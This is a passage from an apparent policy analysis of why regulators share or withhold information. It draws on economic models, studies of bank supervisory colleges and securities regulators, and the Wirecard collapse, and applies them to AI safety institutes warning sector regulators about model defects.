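These results depend on the receiver being unable to verify what it is told. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk as one extreme. At the other extreme, a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. A test result is closer to the second extreme if it comes with the transcripts and the model version, because a medical device regulator could repeat the conversation. An official's estimate of how many patients are at risk is much closer to cheap talk.

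A biased regulator can also report a plain fact truthfully when the same bias would make it report an estimate vaguely. Wolitzky shows that full honesty is possible when the truth can take only a few values and the bias *b* is small enough. Suppose the risk can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, each equally likely. With *b* at 0.1, a cautious regulator has no reason to exaggerate, because claiming the next value up would lead to an action 0.15 higher than it wants, while telling the truth leads to one only 0.1 lower than it wants. Authorities may find it easier to believe each other about whether a model gives a warning at the fortieth message than about its risk on a scale of one to a hundred.

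A second sender can also help. If two authorities report on the same model and the receiver can respond to any contradiction between their reports with an action both dislike, telling the truth can be in both authorities' interest. Wolitzky cautions that such an action may not exist in practice.

A biased party can also be believed when it makes comparisons. In an example Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller with two goods wants only to make a sale, no matter which good it is. A buyer cannot believe the seller's general praise but can believe the seller about which good is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. By the same reasoning, an institute that wanted every developer treated gently could still be believed about which of two models was worse. But if it depended more on one developer than the other, it would be tempted to name the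 other's model.

### When silence costs the holder less

An authority may withhold information even when everyone trusts what it says. Suppose an institute has a finding that, if shared with a medical regulator, would have a one in ten chance of preventing 200 units of harm. The expected benefit to the regulator's mandate is 20 units. The institute values that benefit at only a tenth, or 2 units, and expects sharing to lose it 5 units of the developer's goodwill. Sharing would leave the institute 3 units worse off, so it withholds the finding, even though sharing would produce a net benefit of 15 units overall with the lost goodwill counted in full.

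| Change | Result for the institute if it shares | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 − 5 = −3, against 0 for silence | Withhold |
| A legal duty with an expected penalty of 4 for silence | 2 − 5 = −3, against −4 for silence | Share |
| A use limit that cuts the loss of goodwill to 1 | 2 − 1 = +1, against 0 for silence | Share |
| Information in return worth 4 | 2 − 5 + 4 = +1, against 0 for silence | Share |

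A legal duty to share works only if someone enforces it. If the penalty for silence is 10 units, the institute will share only if it expects to be caught more than three times in ten. Schüler (2003), in *Incentive Problems in Banking Supervision*, likewise considered it crucial to cooperation between European bank supervisors that they have explicit arrangements, with punishment for breaking them. A duty is also hard to apply to the information that supervisors most need. Beck observes that memoranda can require the exchange only of "hard" information, such as balance sheet ratios, but "soft" information about a bank's health often matters more. A duty without exceptions can also force sharing that does more harm than good. If the benefit to the medical regulator were only 4 units, the institute would still have to share, at an overall loss of 1.

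If nothing else changes, the institute will share the finding only if the expected loss of goodwill falls below 2 units. A rule that the recipient may use the finding only as a clue, and must gather its own evidence, might reduce the loss that far. Smaller changes may not be enough, even together. If the loss fell from 5 units to 4 and the regulator offered information worth 1 unit in return, the institute would still lose by sharing.

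The information the institute gets in return has to depend on it sharing first, because information it would receive anyway gives it no reason to share. The institute must also trust that the promised information will arrive. If information worth 4 units has a 70% chance of arriving, its expected value is 2.8, slightly too little to persuade the institute to share.

Incident reports from hospitals could also reverse the choice, because an institute that doesn't know which products use a model may badly underestimate the benefit of a warning. If the reports showed that the benefit was 60 units rather than 20, the institute's tenth would be worth 6, and it would share the finding without any duty or reward.

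Sharing information may damage a regulator's own reputation, apart from any effect on the developer. *Regulation of Multinational Banks in the European Union* (Mikkonen, 2006) describes a model by Boot and Thakor in which a regulator closes too few banks because each closure makes the public doubt its monitoring. An authority that passes on a finding late may likewise reveal that it missed the problem earlier. Boot and Thakor propose giving monitoring and closure to different bodies.

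### The case for keeping regulators apart

Another line of theory holds that regulators can know too much about each other's work. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, assumed that regulators may serve themselves by hiding what they know in exchange for a favour from the company they oversee, such as money or a future job. They showed that dividing tasks and information among several regulators can reduce the damage from such deals.

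In a hypothetical example, a developer would gain 10 units by hiding a defect if nobody knew of any other problem with its model, but only 4 if a second regulator had already found one. A single regulator that knew the full situation could demand a favour worth up to 10 when no other problem had been found. A regulator that didn't know what its counterpart had found would have to limit its demand to 4 to be sure the developer accepted. The government could therefore keep that regulator honest with a much smaller reward than the single regulator would require.

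Laffont and Martimort assume "safe" offers, meaning offers that the company would accept whatever its circumstances, which is why the regulator in this case asks for only 4. Their result does not cover a bolder regulator that might demand 10 and risk a refusal.

Separation may also help regulators carry out their threats. A regulator that threatens to recall a dangerous product may relent when the recall turns out to be expensive, and companies that expect this will take more risks. According to Mikkonen, Martimort showed in another 1999 paper that dividing power between regulators with different information can make such commitments harder to renegotiate.

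A further objection to sharing applies even when no one is corrupt. In *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations*, De Bettignies and Zabojnik (2013) modelled a manager who can tell a worker what she knows about a project the worker has to evaluate, which may weaken the worker's incentive to investigate. A medical regulator that regularly received an institute's results might similarly do fewer tests of its own, so both would miss whatever the institute missed. But unlike the manager, who sets the worker's incentives, an institute has no such control over a regulator.

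The capture argument deserves weight in AI, where a few wealthy developers deal with small public bodies. It is a stronger objection to one agency holding all the information than to an institute passing on information about a particular defect. In Laffont and Martimort's model, the regulators also answer to a government that can combine their reports. If nobody combines the reports, separation still makes each regulator harder to capture, but the triage tool and the bank adviser stay on the market. Sharing can also make capture harder, because a developer that wants to suppress a finding has to win over everyone who has it.

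### Institutes that depend on voluntary access

Because a bank cannot refuse to be supervised, the models of banking leave out the risk that a developer will decline to give an institute its next model. That risk may be the largest disadvantage of sharing for the British institute and CAISI. The 5 units of goodwill in the example could represent a 10% chance of losing access worth 50 units. A legal right to test models would remove most of that expected loss, and the institute would then gain nearly 2 units by sharing. The AI Office already has such a right, so if it withholds a finding from a national regulator, fear of losing access is an unlikely reason. Secrecy rules or a shortage of staff would be more plausible.

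Holthausen and Rønde's point that a bank can exploit differences between its supervisors probably applies more strongly to AI. A developer may be able to choose which institute tests a model first and which version that institute receives. If one institute became known for passing findings to enforcers, developers could take their models to another.

Other assumptions fit AI less well. In the banking game, the home supervisor knows that the host has information and how the host's interests differ from its own. The medical regulator in the fictional case doesn't know about the institute's test, so it cannot treat the institute's silence as a bad sign. It may also not know how much the institute values the developer's goodwill, in which case it cannot tell how far to discount a reassuring message.

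The models also don't supply numbers, so the tenth and the 5 units are invented. Only evidence of how authorities behave, such as statistical studies of bank supervisors, could suggest realistic values. Some officials will care about patients whatever their mandate, and a doctor at an institute might simply phone a colleague at the medical regulator.

Every cheap talk game also has an equilibrium in which the sender's messages mean nothing and the receiver ignores them, even if the two sides want exactly the same thing. Crawford and Sobel argued informally that people would settle on the most informative equilibrium, and Wolitzky describes later work that supports them under extra assumptions. But a medical regulator and a banking supervisor that have never exchanged a warning may not share an understanding of what one would mean.

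## Statistical studies and official reviews of supervisory cooperation

The formal models explain why a bank supervisor might withhold information, but they do not measure how often supervisors do so or how much harm it causes. Economists have studied this by comparing banks and markets whose regulators had agreed to cooperate with those whose regulators had not. Supervisors have also reviewed their own cooperation, mostly by asking one another how well it works. Much of this evidence concerns supervisory colleges.

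### How a supervisory college works

The home supervisor sets up a bank's supervisory college, chooses its members and runs its meetings. Colleges for large banks usually have more than one layer, according to the *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2015) by the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision. A core college of three to ten members brings together supervisors from the countries that matter most to the bank, and a wider college includes other host countries. One bank had a general college of 38 supervisors and no core college. Membership causes disputes, partly because home and host supervisors can disagree about how much a subsidiary matters.

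College members usually sign memoranda of understanding that commit them to share information and keep it confidential. Most memoranda are between two authorities. In 2015, agreements covering a whole college hardly existed outside the European Economic Area.

Most supervisory colleges for the largest banks meet in person at least once a year. Members exchange risk ratings, inspection plans and figures on capital and liquidity, and the bank's managers attend part of the meeting to answer questions. In a joint risk assessment, each host supervisor rates the part of the bank it oversees, and the home supervisor combines the ratings to assess the whole group. EU members then decide together how much capital and liquidity the bank must hold. Elsewhere, colleges generally make no decisions, and each supervisor acts under its own law. A separate crisis management group plans for the bank's possible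 failure, often with some of the same members as the core college.

### Are banks safer when their supervisors cooperate?

The main statistical study is *The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision* (2022), by Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner. They searched supervisors' websites and official documents for agreements among 93 countries from 1995 to 2013. They counted memoranda on sharing information, supervisory colleges, memoranda on handling a crisis, and common supervisors. By 2013, about 12% of the 4,278 pairs of countries had an agreement.

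In an earlier version of the paper, which gives the figures below, Beck and colleagues matched the agreements to 197 banks with foreign subsidiaries. For each bank in each year, they calculated the share of its foreign assets in countries whose supervisors had an agreement with its home supervisor. A bank with 70% of its foreign assets in Poland and 30% in Brazil would score 0.7 if its home supervisor had an agreement only with Poland's. The average score was 0.6.

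They measured a bank's stability mainly by its Z-score, which shows how far its profits would have to fall to wipe out its capital. The formula adds the bank's return on assets to its ratio of equity to assets, then divides the sum by the standard deviation of the return. A bank with a 1% return on assets, equity worth 9% of assets, and a standard deviation of 0.5% has a Z-score of (1 + 9)/0.5 = 20. If its returns became twice as volatile, the score would fall to 10.

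The study compares each bank with its own average over the period and removes year-to-year changes common to all banks. An increase of one standard deviation in cooperation (0.445 on a scale from 0 to 1) was associated with a 24% higher Z-score. The increase was 53% among the smaller half of the banks, and there was no significant effect among the larger half. Both percentages are approximations based on changes in the logarithm, and the exact increases are about 27% and 70%.

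The improvement in stability came from steadier profits. Cooperation had no significant effect on capital or profitability, perhaps because international rules already covered capital, while the riskiness of a foreign loan book is hard to judge from a distance. This fits the idea that the information itself did some good. So does the finding that the link between cooperation and stability was more than twice as strong where the law required a licensed auditor to check banks' accounts. Supervisors apparently gain more from exchanging verified information.

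### The problem of who chooses to cooperate

Countries do not sign these agreements at random, which could bias the estimate in either direction. If supervisors tend to cooperate when their banks are already sound, a simple comparison will overstate the benefit of cooperation. If they sign because they are worried about a bank, the comparison will understate it. Banks can also react to an agreement by moving business out of the countries it covers, which changes their scores.

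Beck and colleagues therefore looked for something that makes two countries more likely to cooperate but has no direct effect on the health of a particular bank. They chose how similarly the two countries vote in the United Nations General Assembly. A "yes" counts as 1, an abstention as 0 and a "no" as −1, and the affinity between two countries is 1 minus the average gap between their votes. Suppose two countries vote the same way on 80 of 100 resolutions, take opposite sides on 10, and split on the remaining 10, with one voting yes and the other abstaining. The gaps add up to 20 + 10 = 30, an average of 0.3 per resolution, so their affinity is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

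Countries with higher affinity were more likely to sign agreements. Beck and colleagues used the votes to predict cooperation for each pair of countries. They calculated each bank's predicted score from the subsidiaries it had at the start of the period, so that its later moves could not affect the result. Banks with higher predicted cooperation were also more stable. The effect was larger than in the simple comparison, which suggests that supervisors do tend to cooperate over fragile banks. But the p-value was 5.2%, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

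The method would fail if political friendship made banks safer in some other way, such as through steadier trade between friendly countries. Beck and colleagues think this unlikely for individual banks, but do not consider their evidence of causation conclusive. They also acknowledge measurement errors, especially in the intensity of each form of cooperation. When they found no information about a pair of countries, they assumed there was no agreement, though they repeated the analysis without those pairs.

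### Why the largest banks may escape the benefit

The lack of an effect for large banks matters because their failures do the most damage. Even the "small" banks in the study had average assets of $22.2 billion, according to the Rotterdam School of Management (2019). Beck and colleagues first suspected that complexity explained the difference. When they divided the banks by number of subsidiaries instead of size, cooperation again helped only the simpler ones.

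In *Incomplete coverage in supervisory cooperation and cooperation externalities*, Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner (2023) examined 254 agreements and found that each covered, on average, only 41% of the operations of banking groups based in the signatory countries. A bank supervised more closely in some countries can take its risks in others, and a bank with subsidiaries in many countries has more places to do so.

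They tested this on 113 banking groups. When an agreement between the home supervisor and other host countries raised a group's coverage by one standard deviation, lending by its subsidiary in a country outside the agreement rose by 20% on average. Those subsidiaries also borrowed more relative to their capital, and their loans were no safer or more profitable. In the strictest test, the researchers compared two subsidiaries in the same country whose parents also shared a home country, so economic conditions in either country could not explain the difference. The shift was weaker when the subsidiary's country had its own agreements with the home country or the other hosts.

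There is a case for wider cooperation, but partial cooperation can make a country outside the agreement worse off. Beck and colleagues estimate that the chance to push risk elsewhere makes two countries 11 percentage points more likely to cooperate. Silvers, an economist who used to work for the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned the Financial Stability Board that people who want to escape oversight may learn which jurisdictions to avoid.

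An AI developer could launch a doubtful product first in a country or sector whose regulator receives no warnings, although it cannot move a defect between countries the way a bank moves loans. Nobody has measured whether developers choose where to launch for this reason.

### The securities regulators' memorandum

Securities regulators have a simpler arrangement than supervisory colleges. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, they created the Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding, a legally non-binding agreement to help one another with investigations. More than 100 regulators have signed it, according to Chicago Booth's *When Financial Regulators Cooperate, Foreign Investors Benefit*. No regulator can investigate or enforce securities law everywhere on its own, and the memorandum addresses this problem, which *Does Regulatory Cooperation Help Integrate Equity Markets?* (Silvers,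 2021) calls the Achilles' heel of global markets.

The signatories joined at different times, so researchers can compare the change in a market after its regulator signed with the change over the same period in markets whose regulators had not yet signed. *Cross-border cooperation between securities regulators* (Silvers, 2020) used this method and found that signing increased cross-border enforcement and made shares cheaper to trade. An earlier account of the research, *The Influence of Cross-Border Cooperation on Equity Market Liquidity* (2018), used 1,128,392 quarterly observations of shares in 59 markets. It found that the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices, which is a cost of trading, narrowed by roughly 7 to 13% for domestic shares. Dealers widen this gap when they fear that the other party knows more than they do, so the narrowing suggests that they feared this less.

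Not all of that improvement came from sharing information. Some regulators may have had to strengthen their own powers to qualify for the memorandum, and this could have reassured dealers even if no foreign regulator ever requested information. Silvers therefore also studied companies listed on foreign markets, which depend most on cooperation between two particular regulators.

*Regulatory cooperation and foreign portfolio investment* (Lang, Maffett and colleagues, 2020) used the holdings of global mutual funds to study the same memorandum, focusing on foreign companies that also list their shares in the United States. The American regulator is supposed to enforce its rules against these companies, but much of the evidence is in their home countries. After those countries signed the memorandum, foreign investment in the companies rose by $110 billion in relative terms.

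That is a large response to a document no court can enforce, and it suggests that a voluntary arrangement can work when members expect to need one another's help again. But the dollar figure and the trading costs reflect what investors believed about regulators, who may have done less than investors assumed. The rise in cross-border enforcement is better evidence of changed behaviour because it measures what regulators did.

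### What supervisors found when they reviewed colleges

In 2010 the Committee of European Banking Supervisors, the predecessor of the European Banking Authority (EBA), reviewed 17 of the 31 colleges that existed in the EU at the end of 2009. The results are in EBA's *Report of the Peer Review on the Functioning of Supervisory Colleges* (2010). Each supervisor first filled in a questionnaire about its own conduct and did not rate the other members of its college. A panel of fellow supervisors then questioned the answers in conference calls. The panel judged the colleges as they stood in March 2010 in three areas:

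| Area | Fully met the requirements | Partly met them | Did not meet them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging information | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Assessing risk | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| Planning and coordinating supervision | 9 | 3 | 5 |

The scores were based on procedure. To score well on information, a college had to exchange it regularly, in both directions and among all members. The panel did not check whether a supervisor had withheld important information, which would have been hard to find out from a questionnaire and a phone call.

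In seven of the 15 colleges with full marks for risk assessment, the home supervisor drafted and adopted the final report after hearing from the hosts. Host supervisors generally believed that the home supervisor had considered their views, but they could not always see how. A college could therefore pass the review even if a host did not know whether its information had made any difference.

EU law at the time required bank supervisors to volunteer "essential" information and to supply "relevant" information on request. Only one of the 17 colleges, Commerzbank's, had formally discussed the difference. Other supervisors called the distinction theoretical and said they knew from experience what was worth sharing. That may be true of people who have supervised banks for years, but a medical regulator would have no such experience when deciding what is essential to a banking supervisor.

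The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) shows that supervisors can sign agreements and still cooperate poorly. According to a 2023 paper by Beck and colleagues, the British supervisor had an agreement with only one of the bank's nine host countries, Mexico, in 2008. In 2009 it signed agreements with Ireland, Poland and Romania. Excluding the bank's Argentine subsidiary, the share of its foreign subsidiaries' assets under an agreement rose from 0.1% to 93%. Yet the 2010 panel gave the RBS college the lowest mark in all three areas. The college had carried out no risk assessment, and its members exchanged too little information between meetings, almost always in pairs. The college had started late, so it may have improved afterwards, but the statistical measure already counts RBS as almost fully covered in 2009.

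A good score did not guarantee a sound bank either. The college for Dexia, a French-Belgian group, received full marks in all three areas. In October 2011 the Belgian, French and Luxembourg governments had to rescue Dexia and break it up. Its supervisors may have shared everything they knew and still been unable to save it, or they may have missed or hidden the danger. A score based on meetings and templates does not show which happened.

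The Basel Committee's 2015 report was less formal, drawing on 13 presentations that supervisors from the Americas, Europe and Asia gave between April 2014 and January 2015 about supervisory colleges they led or attended. Most spoke as home supervisors and passed on feedback from host supervisors, though several hosts described their own experience. The committee wanted to exchange practical lessons, not rate individual colleges.

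Its most useful example concerns a home supervisor that used to share almost nothing confidential in its wider college, even though confidentiality agreements were in place. The host supervisors eventually complained that they were learning little that was not already public. They could complain because they knew that the home supervisor must have more to tell them. It then began to share more, and relations improved.

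Other supervisors reported that some authorities had failed to honour memoranda. The committee concluded that memoranda may be necessary but are not sufficient, and that trust matters at least as much as the legal arrangements. Trust depends on things such as sending the same person to each meeting. Some colleges also got around legal limits on confidential files by discussing matters orally, without formal documents. This helps those present but leaves their successors without a record.

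In 2017 the Basel Committee surveyed its member jurisdictions, both as home and as host supervisors. Its *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2017) describes clear progress, but home supervisors were more satisfied with it than hosts. They more often "strongly" agreed that the amount and type of information was right, while hosts more often chose "agree". Home supervisors largely decide what information a college receives, so their ratings are partly ratings of their own work.

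Respondents also mentioned legal constraints, which the committee described as "real or perceived". Supervisors generally hesitated to share supervisory information with someone who gave no clear reason for wanting it. In the fictional case, the medical regulator could not give a reason because it did not know about the institute's test.

### Does cooperation survive a crisis?

The findings of the statistical studies and the official reviews seem to differ most on crises. Beck and colleagues tested whether the link between cooperation and stability weakened during the global financial crisis, and found no sign that it had. The estimated link grew stronger, though the change was not statistically significant. They also found that banks covered by more cooperation lost less of their stock market value on the worst days for their country's banking sector. This test covers only listed banks,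 about a third of the sample.

Official accounts of the crisis are much more negative. A group chaired by Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the International Monetary Fund, reported to the European Commission in February 2009. It found that in too many cases national supervisors had not been prepared to discuss their banks' weaknesses frankly and early, and that this had eroded trust between them. In 2015 the Basel Committee's members named crisis preparedness as the hardest of its seven principles to carry out. A supervisor with a failing bank has to act quickly and prevent leaks, and both are easier if it tells fewer people. Most hosts in the 2017 survey said they contributed little or nothing to colleges' discussions of crisis preparedness.

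Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides describe different banks. Beck and colleagues ran their crisis test on the smaller half of the banks in their sample, where cooperation had shown an effect. The official accounts mainly concern large international groups, for which the study found no significant benefit even over the whole period. The test also measures whether banks covered by more agreements were more stable. They could have been more stable because supervisors had spotted bad loans years earlier, even if those supervisors stopped talking to each other when the crisis came.

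The official reviews are also weak evidence about cooperation in a crisis. The 2010 panel left the subject out of its review because other groups were handling it, and the later Basel surveys covered preparation in calmer years. A cautious reading is that sharing can make an ordinary bank safer before trouble starts, but an authority that waits for a large failure to learn the facts may well not get them. This agrees with D'Hulster's argument that supervisors' incentives to cooperate worsen as a bank weakens.

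### Meetings held and decisions changed

An authority can attend every meeting and still act exactly as it would have done alone. The studies and reviews differ in how close they come to showing that shared information changed a decision:

| Evidence | Who judged whom | What they counted | Nearest evidence of a changed decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues on bank stability | Economists studied 197 banks | Agreements between supervisors, and banks' stability | Steadier profits at smaller banks |
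| Silvers on securities markets | An economist studied regulators and markets | Dates of signing, enforcement and trading costs | More cross-border enforcement |
| Lang and colleagues | Economists studied mutual funds | Investment in companies listed in the United States | None about regulators' own decisions |
| 2010 peer review | Supervisors rated themselves, and a panel of peers questioned them | Exchanges, risk assessments, plans and inspections | Three colleges agreed on the adequacy of a bank's capital |
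| 2015 Basel report | Supervisors described colleges they led or attended | Practices in 13 presentations | One home supervisor made a bank correct problems that the college had raised |
| 2017 Basel survey | Home and host supervisors answered questions about colleges | Opinions and reported practices | Most supervisors followed up on joint risk assessments |

The 2010 review has the most detailed record of the steps between a meeting and a decision. Members of 14 colleges had inspected a bank together at least once. Members of 15 colleges told each other what inspections, joint or not, had found, but members of only nine also told each other what they had ordered a bank to do as a result. Supervisors were therefore more willing to share findings than decisions, or at least more used to it. A host supervisor that learns of a problem but not the remedy may order a conflicting one, or wrongly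 assume that the home supervisor has dealt with the problem.

The colleges for Nordea, SEB and UniCredit each reached a common agreement on whether the bank's capital was adequate. Such an agreement can change what a bank must do. But the review does not record what each supervisor would have required without the college, so the effect of sharing is unknown even in these cases.

In the clearest practical example in the 2015 report, a home supervisor sent the bank a summary of the problems college members had raised. It expected the bank to correct them, either at head office or in the country concerned, and to report how it had done so. This meant that someone could check the result of the college's discussion. The report also describes a discussion about liquidity risk in one host country that led the home supervisor to strengthen its own methods. Both examples are encouraging, but they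 come from supervisors describing their own colleges, who had little reason to volunteer cases in which nothing changed.

A better study would record what each authority planned to do before it received the information and what it did afterwards, but none of these studies or reviews did so. For now, the rise in cross-border enforcement after the securities memorandum is probably the best evidence that sharing changes what regulators do, and the bank study is the best evidence that it may also reduce harm.

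### From similar tasks to different ones

Nearly all of this evidence concerns authorities that do the same job in different countries. Bank supervisors may compete over who bears a loss, but they agree on what a capital ratio is. About a third of the colleges in the 2010 review had adopted a common template and a common scale for scoring risk. Even so, some supervisors outside the EU told the Basel Committee that they struggled to use the European templates because their definitions and methods differed. An AI safety institute and a medical regulator would begin with far fewer shared definitions and methods.

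The reviews contain a little evidence on how supervisors share information between fields. Several of the banks in the 2010 review belonged to groups that also sold insurance, yet members of only two colleges, those for Crédit Agricole and ING, shared detailed supervisory information from outside banking. Some colleges also exchanged inspection findings on money laundering. The review does not explain why so few shared insurance information. Possible reasons include legal restrictions, a lack of interest and the absence of insurance supervisors from the colleges.

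Crisis management groups are another comparison, because they plan for a bank's failure, which is a different task from supervising a healthy bank. Host supervisors outside the core colleges complained in 2015 that they received little information from these groups. By 2017, the countries that ran both colleges and crisis groups had made the most progress on crisis preparedness. A specialised group can therefore help its members, but someone still has to pass its information to authorities outside it.

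Research on why countries cooperate gives a mixed forecast for AI. Beck and colleagues found that two countries were more likely to have an agreement when a bank failure in one would hurt the other, and less likely when their preferences and institutions differed. In the fictional case, the same model can harm both the hospital and the bank, which favours cooperation, but the authorities responsible for them have very different tasks. In the theory behind the study, however, differences hinder cooperation mainly because countries have to accept a common policy. A medical regulator can act on an institute's warning without adopting any of the institute's policies, so differences in mandate may matter less for warnings than for joint decisions.

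A home supervisor starts with a list of the bank's subsidiaries and can work out which authorities should be in the college, even if it leaves some out. No authority has a comparable list for a general-purpose model, so the institute in the fictional case would not know which regulators to invite.

The evidence therefore applies best to exchanges between authorities that do similar work, such as safety institutes or market surveillance authorities in different countries. The 24% gain in bank stability cannot be used to estimate how much harm a warning between an institute and a sector regulator might prevent. The practical findings are more likely to apply, since in any field officials can leave a memorandum unused and recipients can do more with information that someone has checked. The bank studies also give a reason to be careful about which regulators are left out. If the institute warned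 only the medical regulator, the hospital's patients would be safer, but the developer might have less reason to repair the model for the bank's customers once its most demanding regulator was satisfied.

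## Case reports from finance: Wirecard and Greensill

The studies of supervisory cooperation compare many banks and regulators, but they cannot show what happened to a particular warning. Official investigators traced individual warnings after two collapses in Germany: the payments company Wirecard in June 2020 and Greensill Bank in March 2021. In both cases, several authorities had some of the relevant information before the collapse. Secrecy law explains part of what went wrong at Wirecard but little of what went wrong at Greensill.

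Wirecard processed card payments for merchants. Outside the EU it lacked the necessary licences and relied on partner companies, and it counted the fees that merchants paid those partners as its own revenue. The partners supposedly produced about half of its sales in the first half of 2018. Journalists questioned the accounts from 2015, and the company rejected their allegations. It joined the DAX, Germany's main share index, in September 2018. On 22 June 2020 it announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in the Philippines did not exist, and it filed for insolvency within days.

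The main account of the supervisors' role is ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020). ESMA, the European Securities and Markets Authority, coordinates national supervisors of financial markets. Three days after Wirecard's announcement, the European Commission asked ESMA to investigate. The review covers January 2015 to August 2020 and draws on questionnaires, documents and video calls.

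### Who could examine Wirecard's accounts

Germany split responsibility for checking listed companies' accounts between two bodies. The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a private association founded in 2005, examined the accounts first. Companies took part voluntarily. FREP could question only the people a company had named, and it needed the company's consent to visit its offices or speak to its auditor.

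BaFin, the German financial supervisor, is a public authority that can compel companies to cooperate. It could take over an examination from FREP if the company refused to cooperate or rejected FREP's findings, or if BaFin had "substantial doubts" about the examination. It could also ask FREP to examine a particular company, but it could not tell FREP how to do so or set a deadline. No authority supervised FREP.

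Like an AI safety institute, FREP depended on companies' goodwill, and it believed that companies spoke to it more willingly because it could not punish them. By its own count, only 33 companies refused to cooperate in 1,537 examinations. A refusal sent the file to BaFin. A voluntary examiner can apparently work alongside an enforcer, although many companies may have cooperated to keep BaFin away.

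The Audit Oversight Body, which began work in June 2016, supervised auditors, including Wirecard's auditor, EY. Only the public prosecutor had full powers to investigate fraud. BaFin and FREP were legally required to notify the prosecutor if an examination made them suspect a crime.

### How each body read its own and the others' powers

Neither BaFin nor FREP believed that it could investigate fraud by a company's top managers. FREP thought it could handle fraud by junior employees or in a subsidiary, because the company would normally investigate and FREP could check the corrected figures. But dishonest top managers could give FREP forged documents, and FREP could not ask anyone outside the company whether they were genuine. FREP also lacked money, with a budget of €400,000 for special examinations in 2018. The accounting firm KPMG reportedly had €10 million for the special investigation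 it began for Wirecard in October 2019.

When checking a company's accounts, BaFin could demand documents from the company, its staff and its auditors without the company's consent, but it could not require banks to disclose bank account information. For other tasks, such as policing market abuse, it had wider powers that let it question anyone and search premises. BaFin believed it could not legally use these powers to check company accounts, because the specific rules on accounts overrode the general ones. A law professor agreed in a September 2020 opinion. ESMA recommended giving the wider powers to BaFin, FREP or both.

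The two bodies also disagreed about which of them should act on signs of fraud. After discussing this at a meeting on 1 October 2015, FREP believed that the German system was not designed to investigate suspected crimes. BaFin's understanding was that the system was not designed to investigate them fully, and that FREP was still responsible for examining accounts that might be fraudulent.

FREP argued that BaFin could have taken over the Wirecard examination, since BaFin knew how limited FREP's powers were. BaFin replied that suspected fraud did not give it legal grounds to do so, and that FREP had never raised the possibility. The two bodies had a written agreement to consult each other on significant issues, but they still disagreed when Wirecard collapsed.

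BaFin and FREP also thought the law required strong evidence before they could notify the prosecutor, and ESMA did not test whether they were right. FREP reported suspected fraud only after finding an accounting error, and made such reports about eight companies between 2006 and 2018. If top managers were lying, the evidence would probably have to come from outside the company, but neither body believed it could look there. BaFin notified the prosecutor on 18 June 2020, two days after EY told it that someone had falsified the confirmations of Wirecard's bank balances.

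In February 2019, BaFin asked FREP to examine Wirecard's half-year accounts for 2018. BaFin needed to know what FREP was doing to judge whether it should take over. FREP doubted that it had to report before an examination ended, while BaFin believed that it did. Yet BaFin did not request such a report until after KPMG published its findings at the end of April 2020, and it had never requested one for any other company. The German parliament's research service supported BaFin's reading on 2 July 2020, when Wirecard was already insolvent.

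Until spring 2020, BaFin relied on regular meetings at which FREP gave brief updates. BaFin saw no reason for substantial doubts, partly because examinations that found errors took about 13 months on average. ESMA questioned whether BaFin could judge the quality of FREP's work from so little information.

### Where information stopped

BaFin's duty of secrecy kept it from telling FREP what BaFin's bank supervisors or market abuse team had learned, because FREP was a private body. BaFin could forward a whistle-blower's complaint only with that person's consent, which it could not get if the person was anonymous and did not reply.

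In early 2019 an anonymous whistle-blower sent BaFin a preliminary report on Wirecard by the law firm Rajah & Tann. BaFin did not pass it on to FREP, which obtained it from Wirecard itself in mid-2019. ESMA questioned whether the confidentiality rule required BaFin to withhold the report, since FREP had its own duty of secrecy and an anonymised complaint would be unlikely to reveal its author.

BaFin received another anonymous complaint on 8 June 2020, but FREP did not receive it until 10 July, after FREP had finished the relevant examination. Secrecy explains less of this delay. BaFin's market abuse team had the complaint for the first 22 of the 32 days, then sent it to the accounting team on 30 June. BaFin said the complaint was long and complex. When BaFin asked the whistle-blower for consent, the answer came within days. Wirecard announced the missing money two weeks after BaFin received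 the complaint, so quicker handling would probably have made little difference.

The Audit Oversight Body could share information about a case with BaFin or FREP only if it had concrete signs that a company's accounts were wrong. A breach of audit rules was not enough, because a bad audit does not prove that the accounts are false. This is a fair reason not to accuse the company, but FREP also had to choose which companies to examine, and knowing that an auditor had been careless would have helped it choose.

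Information moved more easily towards the audit body. FREP had referred 43 cases to it since the start of 2017. But on Wirecard, BaFin sent the audit body KPMG's public report on 12 May 2020, which the audit body already had, and first told it about FREP's examinations on 20 May, 15 months after requesting the first one. On 14 August BaFin asked how the audit body's own inquiry was going. BaFin received a reply on 25 August, but its contents are blacked out in the published version of the review.

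FREP also misread one of BaFin's public decisions. In February 2019 BaFin temporarily banned investors from opening or increasing short positions (bets that the share price will fall) in Wirecard. BaFin was also investigating possible market manipulation and had notified the prosecutor. FREP did not know the reason for the ban and took it as a sign that BaFin had grounds to think the allegations against Wirecard were unfounded.

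BaFin told ESMA that FREP had misunderstood the ban. FREP had reason to doubt its inference, because BaFin had asked it that same month to examine Wirecard over the same allegations. BaFin could have prevented the confusion by explaining that the ban was not a judgment on Wirecard's accounts. It could probably have done so without disclosing anything from its market abuse investigation.

### Failures inside BaFin

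Information about Wirecard repeatedly failed to reach BaFin's accounting team, even though no secrecy rule separated BaFin's own departments. Its internal rules let staff see any file they needed for their work, and department heads met regularly.

In May 2015 the *Financial Times* published two articles about Wirecard on its Alphaville blog, and the share price fell by 4% after one and 3% after the other. Neither BaFin's accounting team nor its market abuse team knew of the blog. BaFin's communications department circulated press articles twice a day, but BaFin could not confirm whether it had included these two. The accounting team learned of the two articles in 2017.

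Both teams reacted to a more dramatic warning in 2016, when a report published under the name Zatarra sent the shares down 22% in a day. The market abuse team opened an investigation into possible manipulation on 21 March, about a month later. The accounting team waited until 27 April to ask FREP to add Wirecard to a pool of riskier companies. FREP examined only 40% of that pool, chosen at random, so BaFin's request could only have raised Wirecard's chance of being examined. FREP did not select the company's accounts for 2015, 2016 or 2017.

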